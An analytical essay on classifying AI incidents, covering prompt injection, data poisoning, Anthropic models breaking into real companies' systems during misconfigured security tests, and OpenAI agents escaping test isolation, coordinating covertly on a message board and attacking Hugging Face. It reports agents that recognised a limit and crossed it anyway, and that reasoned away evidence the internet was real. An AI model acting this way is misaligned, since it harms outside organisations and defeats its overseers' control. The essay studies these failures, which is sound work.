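Prompt injection is always both an attack and a misread instruction, because the attack relies on the model mistaking whose instructions it should follow. If the incident is recorded as an attack, the company knows to look for the sender and other victims. The record should also include the model's mistake, so that the developer knows blocking one sender won't be enough.

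Poisoned data can look exactly like a data bug. Suppose a spam filter lets through messages from one company because 250 of its training examples are mislabeled. Retraining without those examples fixes the filter whether an attacker or a careless employee supplied them, so it can't distinguish an attack from a mistake. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical dataset in which malicious samples, at a poisoning rate of 8%, changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half of the patients. A hospital that saw only the doses might suspect a unit conversion error. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as who submitted the examples, when, and whether all the errors benefit the same person.

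Behaviour learned from a faulty reward can persist after a repair. Correcting the reversed sign in OpenAI's code would not have improved a model already trained with that error. The Hugging Face incident had a similar history. In May 2026, OpenAI agents in training began leaving one another notes in an internal service meant for installing software. Training also rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them. The notes were lost in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage. On 8 July, agents using a model trained during that period found another way to exchange messages through the service. The rebuild had not changed the model's weights. When a failure continues after the code is corrected, the investigator therefore has to ask what the model learned before the correction.

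### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, disclosed that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the machines connected to the internet.

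Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's application.

The organisations suffered a cyberattack, but the class depends on which system the investigator is examining. Nobody manipulated Claude's inputs, training data or software to cause the breaches, so they were not an adversarial compromise of Claude. The open connection was a software-style fault, and the evidence for it is strong. Anthropic believes the breaches would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

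In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the harness being the software around the model. It based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that view in a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

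The reruns suggest different explanations for the three models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The prompt had not specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This supports classifying its behaviour as a misread instruction, made worse by the model's carelessness in almost never checking its assumption.

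The internal research model may have stopped by luck when it recognised a real company's name, because the 5.5% stopping rate comes from reruns of that moment. This model had seemed the most reassuring, and in July Anthropic counted the fact that it stopped by itself as a reason for cautious optimism. In some of the other runs, the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of the runs would stop within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

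That model stopped in every rerun when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement said the internet was simulated. Its belief about the environment therefore strongly affected its behaviour, which again suggests a misreading. Adding a command for ending a broken task without a penalty was just as effective. The model used the command in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target had gone, so the original test's lack of a way to give up was part of the problem.

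The Mythos 5 incident is the hardest to classify. In some reruns, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the signs. If a mistaken belief fully explained the incident, correcting that belief should have changed what the model did. Yet when it was told plainly that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

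Anthropic also showed each reply from the outside systems separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly stated that they were real for about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently while pursuing the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which the company treats as inconclusive. The record supports a configuration fault and reckless behaviour, but does not establish whether the model sincerely misread its situation.

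### The Hugging Face intrusion

No single class covers everything that went wrong in the Hugging Face incident. The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. They were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

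| What failed | Main evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test machines | Agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the software-installation service | Software-style fault |
| Some of the test tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them | Software-style fault in the test data, if the tasks were impossible |
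| Rewards in training | Cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during training that sometimes rewarded them | Faulty reward |
| Agents' trust in one another | An agent with doubts resumed its attack after another agent posted "GO" | Resembles prompt injection, but no person planted the message |
| Agents' respect for limits | Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway | None of the three |

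The evidence for the first row is the most direct, because OpenAI identified the flaws and traced how the agents used them. The evidence about rewards is weaker. Cheating became more common while training was rewarding some of it, but other things also changed as the model learned. Training a comparable model without the faulty tasks and giving it the same evaluation would be a stronger test, but very expensive.

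The effect of the "GO" message would be easier to test. An investigator could restart that agent many times from just before it read the message, removing the message in half of the runs. If the agent usually waited in those runs, the message had affected what it did.

OpenAI ran one comparison after the incident. It tested how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and standing instructions used in its customers' products. This is good evidence that the behaviour can be prevented. But the comparison changed the software and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary.

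The two investigations also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many agents already had the text they needed to submit, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's summary also describes this mistaken belief, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

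METR's report is valuable because its investigators were not OpenAI employees and saw the agents' unedited reasoning. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it notes any omission that is important to its conclusions.

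### A system that understands and acts anyway

During the intrusion, one agent read its task correctly, writing, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", meaning Hugging Face. It paused, then continued after the "GO" message. Another agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." None of the three classes fits this behavior, because nobody outside had taken control of the agents, the software flaw that let them out didn't make them attack, and they had not misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

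Other agents read the same message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join, so understanding the limit did not by itself determine what an agent did. Christiano's distinction between trying to do what people want and succeeding at it helps classify this incident, because an agent that honestly misreads an instruction can still be trying to do what people want, while the agents that joined were not.

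An investigator needs two kinds of evidence before calling a failure knowing disobedience. The record should show that the system had correctly identified the limit before it acted, and reruns should show that it still crosses the limit after somebody restates it. Without the reruns, the system's statement of the limit may be a passing remark that had little to do with the action, while crossing the limit again in reruns may only mean that the restatement was still unclear if the record doesn't show that the system had understood it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning is good evidence that they had identified the limit. For Mythos 5, the evidence of both kinds is mixed. It wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. In some follow-up interviews, it admitted that real harm was possible.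 When asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

Evidence from these interviews requires care. Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answer, and that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

A fourth label, "knowing disobedience", would fill the gap, but it describes the system's behavior rather than the cause. The cause may still be a faulty reward, as OpenAI suspects, or poisoned training data, so an investigator should record both the behavior and its cause. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents, so the label would also apply outside security tests. Rewording the instruction is unlikely to fix such a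 failure, so developers may have to change the training.

### Incident databases and their labels

Most people who study AI failures can't rerun the system that failed, so they depend on public reports, which volunteers and researchers collect in databases such as the AI Incident Database. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to add technical causes to that database's entries. Annotators record what the system was for, then use similar incidents and expert knowledge to infer how it worked and why it failed. They mark each label "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in a report and explain their choice.

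In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were "known" and 51.32% "potential", although the annotators had PhD-level expertise. Each incident had on average 1.20 labels for the system's goal, 2.43 for its methods and 3.78 for technical causes of failure. The goal is nearly always known. If every goal label was "known" and the percentages cover all labels together, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were "known". The average of almost four causes suggests that a database that records only one cause per incident would lose much of the information.

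These percentages measure how confident the annotators were, not whether a second annotator would have chosen the same cause. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of incidents on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reviewer labels 60% of incidents as misreadings, 30% as software faults and 10% as attacks. They would agree by chance on 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of incidents. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.24 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.44, so 70% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. Pittaras and McGregor propose using agreement between annotators as a quality threshold for later versions of their data. However, annotators who consult earlier labels may repeat earlier mistakes and appear to confirm them.

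Definitions of failure also differ. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compares software developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the same database. Its definition of an AI failure includes both accidental mistakes and weaknesses exploited on purpose. That suits a study of developers' concerns, but a total that combines the two doesn't show how many incidents were attacks.

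Even a careful reviewer's classification can only be as accurate as the reports it is based on. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor dated 1 September, attributes the Anthropic breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That matched Anthropic's account at the time, but eight days later Anthropic published a revised assessment that put much more weight on the models' behaviour. Anthropic had the full transcripts and the models, and it still changed its classification within six weeks. A reviewer with only a news article should therefore mark most causes as "potential", give the date and source of each label, and check the entry again when the developer or an outside investigator publishes more.
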